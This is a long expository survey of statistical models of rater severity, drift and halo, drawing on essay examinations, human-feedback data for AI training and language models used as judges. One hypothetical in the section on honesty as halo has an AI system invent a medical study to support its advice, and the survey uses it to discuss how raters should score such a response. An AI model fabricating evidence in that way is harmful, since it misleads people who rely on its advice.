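A single bias shifts all of a rater's scores in the same direction, so it can't represent a rater who is reluctant to give the top mark but otherwise scores normally. DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, presents a version of the hierarchical model that can, and applies it to several tests from the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. It keeps the ideal rating but changes the second stage. In the form that Molenaar and colleagues give:

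ln( P(score k or higher) / P(score below k) ) = λξ − cₖ

The detection parameter, λ, measures how strongly the rater's impression responds to the ideal rating. The response criteria, cₖ, set how strong the impression must be for the rater to give each score. A severe rater has high criteria. A central rater has a low criterion for leaving the bottom score and a high one for reaching the top.

For example, a rater with a detection parameter of 3 might have criteria of 1.5, 4.5, 7.5 and 10.5 for scores 1 to 4. Work with an ideal rating of 4 creates an impression of 12, which exceeds the last criterion by 1.5, so the rater gives it a 4 about 82% of the time. Raising only the last criterion to 12 reduces that chance to 50% and doesn't change the chances of a 0, 1 or 2 for any work.

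The signal detection model measures how well raters distinguish good work from poor work separately from how strict they are. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) expresses the ability to distinguish them as a single number. When raters can only pass or fail a response, the number is the chance that a rater passes truly good work minus the chance that they pass truly poor work. A strict rater who passes 60% of good work and 10% of poor work scores 0.5, and so does a lenient one who passes 90% and 40%. A careless rater scores 0 because they pass good and poor work equally often. A rater who prefers the work the model classes as poor has a negative score, which at least distinguishes complete disagreement from carelessness.

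The original signal detection models assume that a rater distinguishes equally well between every pair of neighbouring categories. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) drops this assumption. Its model could describe a rater who easily recognises a poor essay but can hardly tell a good one from an excellent one. However, it requires estimating more parameters for each rater.

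### Adding consistency to the Rasch model

Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, avoid the ideal rating altogether. They point out that a hierarchical model must estimate an ideal rating for every piece of work, which leaves less data for each estimate. Instead, they multiply the many-facet formula by a consistency parameter, c, for each rater and a discrimination parameter, d, for each task:

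ln( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = c × d × (θ − β − α − τₖ)

Each rater has their own thresholds, τₖ, so the thresholds can capture centrality or any other overuse of particular scores, which Uto and Ueno call range restriction. Suppose d is 1 and the expression in brackets is 1 for the step from a 3 to a 4. When choosing between those two scores, a rater with a consistency of 2 gives the 4 with a probability of 0.88. The probability falls to 0.62 for a rater with a consistency of 0.5, whose scores depend less on the quality of the work.

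Because only the product of c and d affects the probabilities, Uto and Ueno require the discrimination parameters to multiply to 1.

Their model still treats several ratings of one essay as independent evidence about its writer, a fault that the hierarchical model corrects. Mignemi and colleagues deal with this by adding a term for how well each person did on each task. The term is the same for every rater of that work.

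Uto and Ueno also directly tested what the parameters measure. Thirty-four university students wrote essays on four topics and then scored one another's. Ten more students scored the same essays. Three of them were told to read each essay in under 15 seconds, four to overuse certain scores, two to be strict and one to be lenient.

The severity parameter worked well. The two strict raters had severities of 0.77 and 0.81, higher than all 34 ordinary raters, and the lenient rater was the most lenient of all. Uto and Ueno had expected the three hurried raters to be inconsistent, but on the consistency parameter all three appeared more consistent than 24 of the 34 ordinary raters. One of the strict raters, with a consistency of 0.43, appeared less consistent than every ordinary rater, and three of the four raters who overused certain scores had even lower consistency.

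Most of the raters with low consistency in this experiment had followed an instruction to use the scale differently, and the raters who spent the least time on the work were not among them. An analyst who used the consistency parameter to find careless raters would therefore have removed the wrong people. However, three hurried raters are too few to prove much, and a quick look may be enough to judge a student essay roughly. People told to hurry are also not the same as people who click without reading.

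### Where the ideal rating comes from

In the hierarchical model, raters are more consistent the closer their scores are to the ideal rating, after accounting for their bias. Patz and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal rating is essentially a consensus, because the model estimates it from the raters' pooled scores.

In the first analysis of the Florida study, Rater 36 had a spread of 0.05, the lowest of the seven raters. With all six ratings per response included, the spread was 0.37, and the two 95% intervals did not overlap. Rater 36's own 557 scores were the same in both analyses, but the additional raters had disagreed with some of them, which changed the model's estimates of the right answers.

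A rater's influence on the consensus also depends on how well they agree with it. When the model estimates an ideal rating, it weights each score by 1/s², where s is the rater's spread, so away from the ends of the scale a rater with a spread of 0.5 counts sixteen times as much as one with a spread of 2. Someone who departs from the majority therefore gets a larger spread and less weight, which moves the ideal ratings closer to the majority's view. This is useful if the person was clicking at random, but if they were applying a different standard, the model treats that standard as error and gives it little weight in the ideal ratings.

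A rater's dissent can resemble different kinds of error, depending on its pattern. Suppose that half of a rater's responses concern a contested topic, and the rater scores all of those two points below the consensus and matches it exactly on the rest. The differences average −1 and have a standard deviation of 1, so the model would classify the rater as severe and rather inconsistent. Yet the rater is not severe about ordinary responses and follows a regular rule. If the rater instead scored half of the contested responses two points above the consensus and half two points below, the average difference would be zero and the dissent would appear only in the standard deviation.

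Examination boards reduce this problem by choosing raters who already share the standard. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes a scoring project in which raters studied responses that illustrated each score, then had to match the set scores on at least seven of ten test responses. They had two attempts, and they failed an attempt if any score was more than one point off. A consensus among raters who passed is likely to resemble the rubric, while an unscreened panel could agree on something else.

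Researchers can also replace the consensus with expert scores. Wind's *Rater agreement, error, and accuracy* measured accuracy directly by comparing 20 raters' scores for 365 essays from a Georgia school examination with an expert committee's scores. This prevents a majority of ordinary raters from defining the right answer, but it doesn't show why a rater disagrees with the experts.

Suppose that Ana, in the invented example, is the expert and her scores are the ideal ratings. Ben always scores one point below her, so his spread is close to zero. His bias could be anywhere between −1.5 and −0.5, because any bias in that range predicts the same scores for a rater this consistent. Cal, who is careless, differs from Ana by −1, −3, 2, −3, 1 and 0. Dee, the dissenter, differs from her by 0, 0, 0, −4, −2 and 2. Both sets of differences add up to −4, and their squares add up to 24. Once the ideal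 ratings are known, the model estimates a rater's bias and spread from these two totals alone. It would therefore distinguish Ben from the other two but give Cal and Dee the same bias and spread.

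## How are drift and halo detected?

Simple rater models assume that a rater keeps the same standard throughout and judges each criterion separately. Drift violates the first assumption because the rater's standard changes over time. Halo violates the second because an overall impression, or a single criterion, influences the rater's other scores.

### Severity that changes over time

A rater may move gradually away from the agreed criteria during a session, or may apply them differently from one session to the next. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, called the gradual movement rater drift and the difference between sessions scale instability, but the same models can represent both. Researchers give each rater a separate severity, αₜ, for each period t, such as an hour or a day:

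ln( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − β − αₜ − τₖ

Splitting a rater's work into periods leaves fewer ratings for each estimate. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) therefore assumes that a rater's severity each day is probably close to the previous day's. How close depends on the rater's own drift parameter, which is the standard deviation of the daily changes in severity.

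Uto had ten raters score 134 essays by Japanese university students over four days, a quarter of the essays each day. Over that time, the severity of eight raters varied by less than 0.35 logits, while that of the other two varied by 0.78 and 0.99. On the first day, the harshest and most lenient raters were 2.35 logits apart, so severity differed more between raters than it did for any one rater over the four days.

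Drift had even less effect in the testing programme described in Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, adding up to less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. But this is a net figure. The essay raters became slightly harsher on some criteria and moderately more lenient on others, and such changes partly cancel out.

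Individual raters can be much less steady. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the examiners of a national English writing paper from 2002 to 2014 and found that their severity and consistency in one administration poorly predicted those in the next. In *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points*, Hung and Wang (2012) report on five managers who assessed 238 workers on four occasions. The managers' severity followed no predictable pattern, though the same manager was always the harshest. Uto's assumption of gradual change may suit consecutive days better than widely separated occasions.

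Severity can also depend on what the rater has just read. The model by Mignemi and colleagues includes a term for the quality of the previous person's work, so it can account for a rater who is harsher after reading strong work.

### A changing rater or changing work

If the average score a team of raters gives falls between March and April, the raters may have become stricter or the work may have become worse. The scores alone don't show which happened, just as they don't show which of two groups of raters is stricter when the groups scored none of the same work.

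Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, encountered this problem while studying an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings, in batches, from March to August 2026. The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. But a second reviewer had joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for this difference, scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations a month, an improvement that the new reviewer's severity had hidden.

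Zhang and Esposito could make that adjustment because the two reviewers had worked on the same batches. But nobody scored the March recordings again in August, so if both reviewers had become more lenient together, the data would look the same as if the agent had improved. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this and assume that the reviewers' standards were stable. They also have some evidence of improvement from outside the ratings. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, although users may have become less inclined to complain.

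The two explanations can be separated only if raters score some of the same work in both periods. One method is to mix in anchor papers that experts have already scored, as the English school examinations did. Because the papers stay the same, a change in a rater's scores on them means the rater has changed. Another method is trend scoring, which Donoghue and Sgammato's *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* describes as common practice. Raters on the second occasion re-score a sample of responses from the first. If those responses averaged 3.4 the first time and 3.1 the second, stricter scoring accounts for the drop of 0.3.

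Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a version of re-scoring in which a different set of raters scores the sample. The difference between the two sets of scores is enough to put the two years' results on one scale, but it doesn't show that any individual rater changed. Uto's study needed no anchor papers because each rater received the essays in a different random order, so others had already marked the essays that one rater marked on the last day.

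### Fatigue, new guidelines or a change of mind

Uto also recruited raters who changed their severity as instructed. The table compares three of them with Rater 4, who received no such instruction. All figures are in logits, and higher numbers mean greater severity.

| Rater | Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Drift parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | −0.99 | −1.60 | −0.95 | −0.61 | 0.63 |
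| 11 | Become harsher | −2.02 | −1.80 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.14 |
| 12 | Become more lenient | 1.24 | 0.54 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.56 |
| 13 | Alternate | −0.60 | 0.27 | −1.16 | 0.29 | 1.22 |

The model recovered all three instructed patterns. It also gave Rater 4 a larger drift parameter than Rater 12, who had changed on purpose. The estimates measure how far a rater moved but not why.

Suppose three people rating AI responses each become 1 logit more severe in their second week. Gil is tired. Hana has received new guidelines that lower the score for unsupported claims. Ivo still has the old guidelines, but after reading many confident errors he decided he had been too forgiving of unsupported claims. If all three give the same scores, αₜ is the same for each of them and fits them equally well.

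Other evidence can narrow down the cause. New guidelines should affect the ratings of everyone who receives them, starting on the same date. Fatigue might ease after a rest, although Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found that raters of essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, scored less accurately after longer gaps between scoring days. An interaction term for content and period might show that Gil had become harsher about everything, and Hana and Ivo only about unsupported claims. But it could not distinguish Hana from Ivo, so the analyst would also need to know what instructions they had received, or ask them.

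Anchor papers could make matters worse. If experts set the scores under the old guidelines, Hana would appear to drift because she was following the new ones. Ivo's scores would also differ from the experts', and the Center for Assessment notes that testing programmes may retrain or dismiss raters for such differences. The three cases call for different responses. Someone should probably re-score Gil's second week. Hana's out-of-date ratings are those from her first week. Whether to correct Ivo depends on whether the developer hired him to apply its standard or his own. Changing his mind once doesn't make him an unstable rater, but it takes further ratings to find out whether he keeps to his new view.

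### Work that is good on every criterion

The usual signs of halo are high correlations between criteria and little variation within each profile, the set of scores a rater gives one piece of work. A rater who gives an essay 4 for ideas, 4 for organisation and 4 for grammar may have formed one impression and repeated it, but good writers are often good at all three. Psychologists call the real association between qualities true halo, and the part that raters add illusory halo. Careless raters also produce flat profiles when they pick one number for each response and repeat it down the form.

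Correlations between ratings are a poor guide to true halo, which is how closely the rated qualities actually go together. In the experiment in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated videotapes that varied widely in true halo, but only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations between their ratings.

One way to separate the two kinds of halo is to have different people score each criterion. *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) had several groups of 40 raters score 2,000 school essays. Four groups each scored one criterion (development, organisation, voice or conventions such as spelling), and a fifth scored all four. Correlations between criteria averaged 0.54 when different people scored them and 0.67 when the same people did. About four-fifths of the apparent halo therefore remained when no rater could carry an impression from one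 score to another.

The correlation of 0.54 may already include some halo, because raters who score only one criterion, such as organisation, still read the whole essay, and poor spelling could influence all of them. Some of the increase from 0.54 to 0.67 may also come from ordinary severity. Different pairs of raters scored different essays, and a harsh pair would lower all four scores together, which raises the correlations even if the pair judged every criterion separately.

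Researchers can also detect halo by comparing raters with experts. Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, had 200 trainee teachers score stories that Year 6 pupils had written in English as a foreign language. If experts find the grammar of two stories equally good but the spelling of one much worse, and trainees tend to give that story a lower grammar score, spelling has probably influenced them. Across nine criteria, spelling and vocabulary had the most influence on other scores. The trainees' grammar scores depended more on other qualities of the text than on the grammar. The method relies on the experts' scores being free of halo.

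Experiments that alter the work being rated avoid that assumption. Trüb and colleagues summarise one by Jansen and colleagues, in which teachers received versions of the same essays with good or poor spelling. Spelling affected the scores for supporting arguments, grammar, vocabulary and task completion, but not for the introduction and conclusion. Because only the spelling differed, the essays' other qualities could not explain the differences in scores. Such experiments are limited because they use only a few texts. Some of spelling's effect on the other scores may also be legitimate, since readers can miss an argument if they can't make out the words.

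Researchers also try to detect halo in ordinary data with statistical models. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) tested a model that sorts raters into two classes. Normal raters give lower scores on harder criteria, while halo raters treat all criteria as equally hard. In one set of TestDaF essays, the model classed three of twelve raters as halo raters with at least 95% probability. But it fitted no better than a model without halo, and changed examinees' ranks by less than one place on average. The two classes are also hard to tell apart when the criteria are about equally hard. And a rater who sincerely thought the essays were as strong on the hard criteria as on the easy ones would look like a halo rater.

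### Honesty as halo or as a priority

Suppose an AI system answers a medical question in clear prose but invents a study to support its advice, and a rater gives it 1 each for honesty, helpfulness and clarity. Eckes and Jin list three possible sources of halo: a general impression, one feature that dominates the rater's perception, and failure to distinguish the criteria. A rater who cares most about honesty could easily be mistaken for one whose perception is dominated by a single feature.

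If the developer removed the invented study and all three scores rose, we would know that dishonesty had lowered them, but not whether it should have. That depends partly on what each criterion means. If the rubric defines clarity as how easy the prose is to follow, the invented study is irrelevant and the low clarity score is an error, even if the rater's concern is sincere. A low helpfulness score is easier to defend, because a rater can reasonably argue that medical advice based on invented evidence does not help anyone. If the form also asks for overall quality and leaves the weights to the rater, a rater who bases that score on honesty is expressing a moral priority that the rubric allows.

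The rater's other scores provide some evidence. A rater who distinguishes clear from muddled prose among honest responses, but gives every dishonest response a 1 on all criteria, probably understands clarity and is treating honesty as a condition for any credit. If the rater also gives each honest response similar scores on all criteria, that would suggest the scores reflect a general impression. The developer could also remind the rater what clarity means. A rater who accepts the rubric should then raise the clarity score, but might still defend the 1 for helpfulness.

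Having different people score each criterion would keep the concern about honesty out of the clarity scores. But it could also remove a defensible judgment from the helpfulness scores if the people giving them did not check whether the study existed.

Even halo in the ordinary sense isn't always harmful. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* cites the argument that a sound overall impression can make specific scores more valid, so controlling for that impression sometimes does more harm than good.

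### Language models as essay raters

Language models now mark essays too, and researchers can have them all score the same work repeatedly, which would be impractical with people. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data (pre-registration), although only the author's own records show when the plan was made. Twelve models from four companies scored 977 Brazilian practice essays written in Portuguese, on five criteria worth 1,000 points in total. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had marked each essay. Each model scored each of its essays three times.

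Sunkavalli measured severity as the average difference between a model's scores and the human scores. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below. The correlations between the models' scores and the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so they did not reveal this 219-point gap. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Rewording the English rubric changed the order of the models considerably.

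To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model and took the residuals, the differences between actual and expected scores. A judge shows halo if their residuals on different criteria rise and fall together. The planned comparison was between language models scoring the Brazilian essays and people scoring two sets of the English essays. Halo averaged 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for the people, a difference just large enough to meet the pre-registered margin. But when Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, the models showed less halo. On one set, the models' median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

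The human raters' scores were the same in both analyses, but their measured halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, probably because the second analysis put them on a panel made up mostly of language models. A rater who judges an essay more favorably than the panel does on every criterion has positive residuals throughout, and the statistic counts this as halo. It therefore cannot distinguish a rater who lets one impression influence every score from one who disagrees with the majority about the whole essay.

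A more direct test was to ask six of the cheaper models to score each criterion in a separate request. This reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16.

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer versions on the same Brazilian essays. Agreement here is weighted kappa with the human scores.

| Change of version | Change in average score (out of 1,000) | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
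| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | No clear change |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance would explain. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen a fall of 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. Re-scoring 20 anchor essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts in severity. Detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

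When two versions of a model can be compared side by side, it is easy to show that the rater changed rather than the essays, but harder to explain why. Sunkavalli accessed the models through a hosting service, so a shift could come from the model or from the software that runs it.

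## What do severity models find in human feedback data?

Before AI researchers borrowed models from examination research, they had noticed that raters use scales differently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on learning from human feedback, reports that two good labellers often differed by "a (noisy) monotonic transform". Roughly, they ranked responses in the same order but gave them different numbers, as severe and central raters do. The researchers therefore had to normalise the ratings.

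Severity cancels out when a rater compares two responses. If a rater scores every response one logit lower than other raters do, the difference between any two responses stays the same. Severity models therefore need scores for single responses. Developers mostly train AI models on comparisons, but they often use scores to evaluate the finished models.

### Fifteen raters of news summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet Rasch model to scores that OpenAI had collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In that study, researchers used people's choices between pairs of summaries to train language models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested the models on news articles. The news summaries differed so much in length that direct comparisons would have been difficult, so the researchers asked for scores from 1 to 7 instead.

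The data contain 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 articles. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, the human-written reference summaries, and the first three sentences of each article.

Most summaries had only one rater. On the 371 that at least two people scored, weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. These figures are low partly because the scores clustered near the top of the scale. Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but when most scores are 7s, much of that agreement is expected by chance, and kappa corrects for it.

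Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that most raters were close to average severity. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale much more than the others. The same rater's severity and tendency to use the middle of the scale varied by source, although many of those estimates came from few ratings.

The adjustment changed which model looked best. By average score, the top model was T5, the largest in the study. A model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on news summaries came second, and one of the same size trained on human feedback came third. After the adjustment, this third model and a smaller one trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and above the human-written references. The references were a weak benchmark, since OpenAI's labellers preferred the first three sentences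 of the article to them. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that developers who rely on raw averages could select an inferior system.

### Nineteen separate scales

The new ranking compares results from 19 separate analyses. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to add the source of each summary to the model as another facet, but they could not estimate it because of identification problems. These probably arose because each summary comes from only one source, so adding 1 logit to a source's quality and subtracting 1 logit from the quality of each of its summaries would leave every probability unchanged. They therefore fitted the model to each source separately and averaged the estimated quality of its summaries.

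Each of these fits has its own zero. Suppose the zero is set at the raters' average severity, as in Eckes's analysis of essays, and the average summary is at 2 logits for source X and 1.5 for source Y. X is half a logit better only if the raters were, on average, equally strict towards both sources. If they were half a logit stricter towards Y, perhaps because its phrasing sounded mechanical, the two sources are equally good. The scores would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to distinguish the two.

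The scale's zero point also depends on who scored each source. If fourteen raters are equally severe and Rater 10 is 3 logits more severe, including Rater 10 raises the average severity by 0.2 logits. Resetting that average to zero then lowers the estimated quality of every summary in the fit by 0.2 logits.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say the ranking changed because lenient raters had scored some sources, which made them look good, while severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored the larger human-feedback model. But they also report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A severe rater who does this lowers the averages of all 19 sources by about the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. Differences in overall severity could therefore change the ranking only through the raters who skipped some sources.

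Part of the change certainly had another cause, because the larger human-feedback model already ranked above the one trained on news when Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a simpler model with no terms for raters. The simpler model required rounding the average scores, which could explain the reversal. So could the separate zeros, or the conversion to logits, which stretches differences near the top of the scale. The size of a logit may also vary between fits, because Rasch estimates spread further apart when ratings are more consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the four criteria rise and fall together, ranged from 0.77 for one source to 0.92 for another.

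A single analysis of all the summaries would make the comparison safer. The analyst could give each rater one severity for all their work, estimate the quality of every summary, and average those estimates by source, without adding a facet for source. All 371 summaries with more than one rater would help link the raters. The separate fits had only about 20 such summaries each, and connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 pairings.

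This approach assumes that each rater is equally strict towards every source. Interaction terms could show whether some raters were harsher than others towards a particular source, but no analysis of these scores could detect a prejudice that all fifteen raters shared. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept. Their reanalysis is good evidence that the choice of statistical model can change which AI system looks best, but weaker evidence that the human-feedback models really were the best.

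### Severity instead of agreement

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, planned for differences in rater severity before they collected any ratings. They wanted to measure how hateful social media comments are on a continuous scale, so they first described eight levels, from speech that counters hatred to support for genocide. They then wrote ten questions to ask about each comment. These covered its sentiment; whether it was hate speech; whether it was respectful, insulting, humiliating or dehumanising; whether it called a group inferior; whether it attacked or defended that group; and whether it called for violence or mass killing.

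For the resulting Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 11,143 crowdworkers in the United States labelled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Less than 1% of online comments are hate speech, so the researchers used a preliminary model to find more of the relevant ones. Each worker received 26 comments. Six came from a small reference set that illustrated the levels, and the other 20 each went to four workers. Kennedy and colleagues confirmed that this design connected all the workers in one network, which is necessary for comparing their severities. As on other hate speech scales, a severe worker labels less content hateful.

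The workers did not agree much. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was below 0.5 for all ten questions. Kennedy and colleagues argue that low agreement, which many projects would treat as a sign of bad data, is acceptable as long as each rater interprets the questions consistently. Severity then summarises the rater's style, and the model can adjust for it.

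For example, suppose a comment's hatefulness equals the difficulty of a yes-or-no question. A worker with a severity of −2 says yes 88% of the time, and one with a severity of 2 says yes 12% of the time. They disagree 79% of the time, compared with 50% for two workers of average severity, even though all four answer exactly as the model predicts. High agreement can also be misleading, as it was for the two harshest essay raters in Eckes's data.

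Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, gives another example, from ratings of mathematics lessons in American schools. When small language models scored how well teachers explained things, their scores had a correlation of 0.46 with those of a randomly chosen human rater, while the human raters' correlation with one another was only 0.27. But Hardy estimated that lasting differences between teachers accounted for 0.15 of the variation in the human raters' scores and 0.00 of the variation in the models' scores, which made the models' scores useless for telling which teachers explained things well.

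Although there is a good case against using agreement alone, it still influenced which workers Kennedy and colleagues kept. They removed anyone with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37. Because infit depends on what the rest of the panel thinks, this rule would have removed both Dee, the dissenter in the invented example, and Cal, the careless rater. Removing the workers whom severity describes badly also makes it a better summary of those who remain.

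Another of their checks relied less on other workers' opinions. The survey skipped most of the questions about a comment if a worker answered that it was not about any identity group, so workers in a hurry had a reason to give that answer. At least six of the 26 comments were known to be about such a group, but one cluster of workers identified only about one. Kennedy and colleagues removed everyone who identified a group in fewer than 20% of the comments they rated. After further checks, including those for speed, location and extreme severity, they had excluded 3,524 workers, or 31.6%.

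Kennedy and colleagues estimated the reliability of the severity differences among the workers at 0.94 out of 1. This is probably too high, because the model treats a worker's ten answers about one comment as independent evidence, much as the standard Rasch model does with several ratings of one essay. They planned to correct for this in later work.

Researchers on this project have also described severity in different ways. Kennedy and colleagues called it "survey interpretation bias" and wanted to remove its influence on the hate speech score. Sachdeva and colleagues, mostly the same people, called it the annotator's perspective and treated disagreement as information worth keeping. They also suggested giving each annotator's severity to a neural network, so that it could predict how hateful a stricter or more lenient person would find a comment. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring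 Hate Speech*, which accompanies the public release of the corpus, still uses the word "bias". Both papers use the same formula, and its estimates can't determine which name is right.

### Language models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used the corpus to compare nine language models with the human raters. Each model answered the ten questions for each of 70 comments from the reference set. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from the human ratings, then estimated each model's severity and the thresholds between answers.

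All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, so they flagged content more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are about 1.2 times those of a rater with zero severity and the same thresholds, and Llama's are about 3.6 times. Among a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

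These severities depend partly on how the researchers asked the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, putting the question about genocide first, four of the nine models became significantly more severe. The odds of giving the less hateful of two neighbouring answers rose by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. Asking the questions one at a time changed the severity estimate for MiniMax M2.5 from −0.40 to −1.03.

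A single severity estimate for each model also hides differences between questions. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated an interaction term for each of the 90 combinations of model and question, and 30 were significant. Every model was more likely to label a comment as hate speech than its overall severity would predict, but the models were generally less likely than predicted to label a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide.

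For example, one comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of human raters considered it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. It appears to be the comment that Kennedy and colleagues chose to illustrate hostility, the level below dehumanisation. If so, the models that answered no were closer to the researchers' classification than most of the human raters were. Another comment described violence against disabled people. 75% of human raters labelled it genocidal, but only one model did. The survey asked whether the comment called for deliberately killing a large group of people. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read such questions more literally than the human raters did, which may have been what the question required.

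They also tested whether the models' severity depended on the group a comment targeted, using a larger set of 5,990 comments. Of the 126 interaction terms (nine models by 14 groups), 82 were significant. Chance would produce only about 13, even at the loosest threshold they mark (p < 0.1). All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than it predicted.

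Sachdeva and Boudol interpret these results as the models' sensitivity to the target's identity, but the differences could also come from the human raters. The analysis fixes each comment's hatefulness at the human estimate, so if the human panel underrated hatred of Muslims, a model that judged those comments correctly would show the same interaction. About 42% of the annotators were Christian and 21% atheist, while Muslims were a small minority. Annotators tend to rate comments about their own groups as more hateful, so this panel may have underrated hatred of Muslims. All nine models deviated in the same direction, but this doesn't show that the human ratings were wrong, because the models may share a bias from similar training.

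Setting the scale from the models' answers alone would not solve this problem. When Sachdeva and Boudol did this, the comments fell in nearly the same order as on the human scale (the rank correlation was 0.92). But the thresholds for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, which suggests that the models did not use "agree" and "strongly agree" as successive steps. The models' answers about violence had nevertheless agreed closely with one another (alpha was 0.76).

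### Were the severe raters wrong?

Researchers can adjust for severity without checking whether the severe raters made mistakes. In the summarisation data, Raters 4, 10 and 12 stood out because most of the others gave so many 7s. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest that the scores may have been high because the summaries were very good, or because the raters could not distinguish the levels of the scale. If the second explanation is correct, the severe raters may have been the better judges.

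Suppose a summary contains one small detail that is not in the article, which limits its accuracy score to 5. Rater 10 checks the article and gives the summary a 5, while two other raters skim the article and give the summary a 7. If this happens often, the model will estimate that Rater 10 is severe and treat a 5 from Rater 10 as a sign of a better summary than a 5 from another rater. Rereading the articles could show whether Rater 10 was right, in which case the adjustment would have made the accuracy estimates worse. Scores for overall quality would be harder to check because the instructions left them partly to the rater's judgment.

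OpenAI's researchers compared labellers' judgments with their own, using choices between pairs of summaries rather than scores. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so an individual researcher's judgment was not a very reliable standard. After the researchers had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have helped them notice something they had missed or clarified what they were looking for, but some may simply have given way to a colleague.

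Some of the labellers' disagreement with the researchers was probably random. Using the most common choice of three labellers, instead of one labeller's choice, raised agreement from 72% to 77%. Pooling choices reduces the effect of individual lapses, but it would not remove a difference in standards that most labellers shared.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also reports that leaving out workers with low agreement rates did not make the reward model more accurate. Those workers may have made more mistakes or had different ideas about what makes a good summary, but their choices were apparently still useful for predicting which summaries people would prefer.

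## When is severity a value rather than an error?

A rater who gives summaries low scores for overall quality may have noticed everything that other raters noticed but hold summaries to a higher standard. A severity model could give the same estimate for a rater who overlooked the summaries' merits. Whether a developer should correct for severity depends partly on who has the right to set the standard.

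### Who sets the standard

The argument for treating some severity as a value has five steps:

1. A score is an error only if it departs from a standard that the rater was supposed to apply.
2. In an essay examination, the testing body has the authority to set that standard, and markers agree to apply it when they take the job.
3. In some feedback tasks nobody has set a standard. The developer asks raters for their own opinions and leaves it to them how high to put the bar.
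4. A severity model cannot supply the missing standard. It usually sets zero at the panel's average, and people who give their own opinions have no duty to match the average.
5. In those tasks, therefore, a constant shift is not in itself an error. It may be a considered view of how high the bar should be.

A rater's severity may reflect their values, but the rater could also be tired or have misread the instructions.

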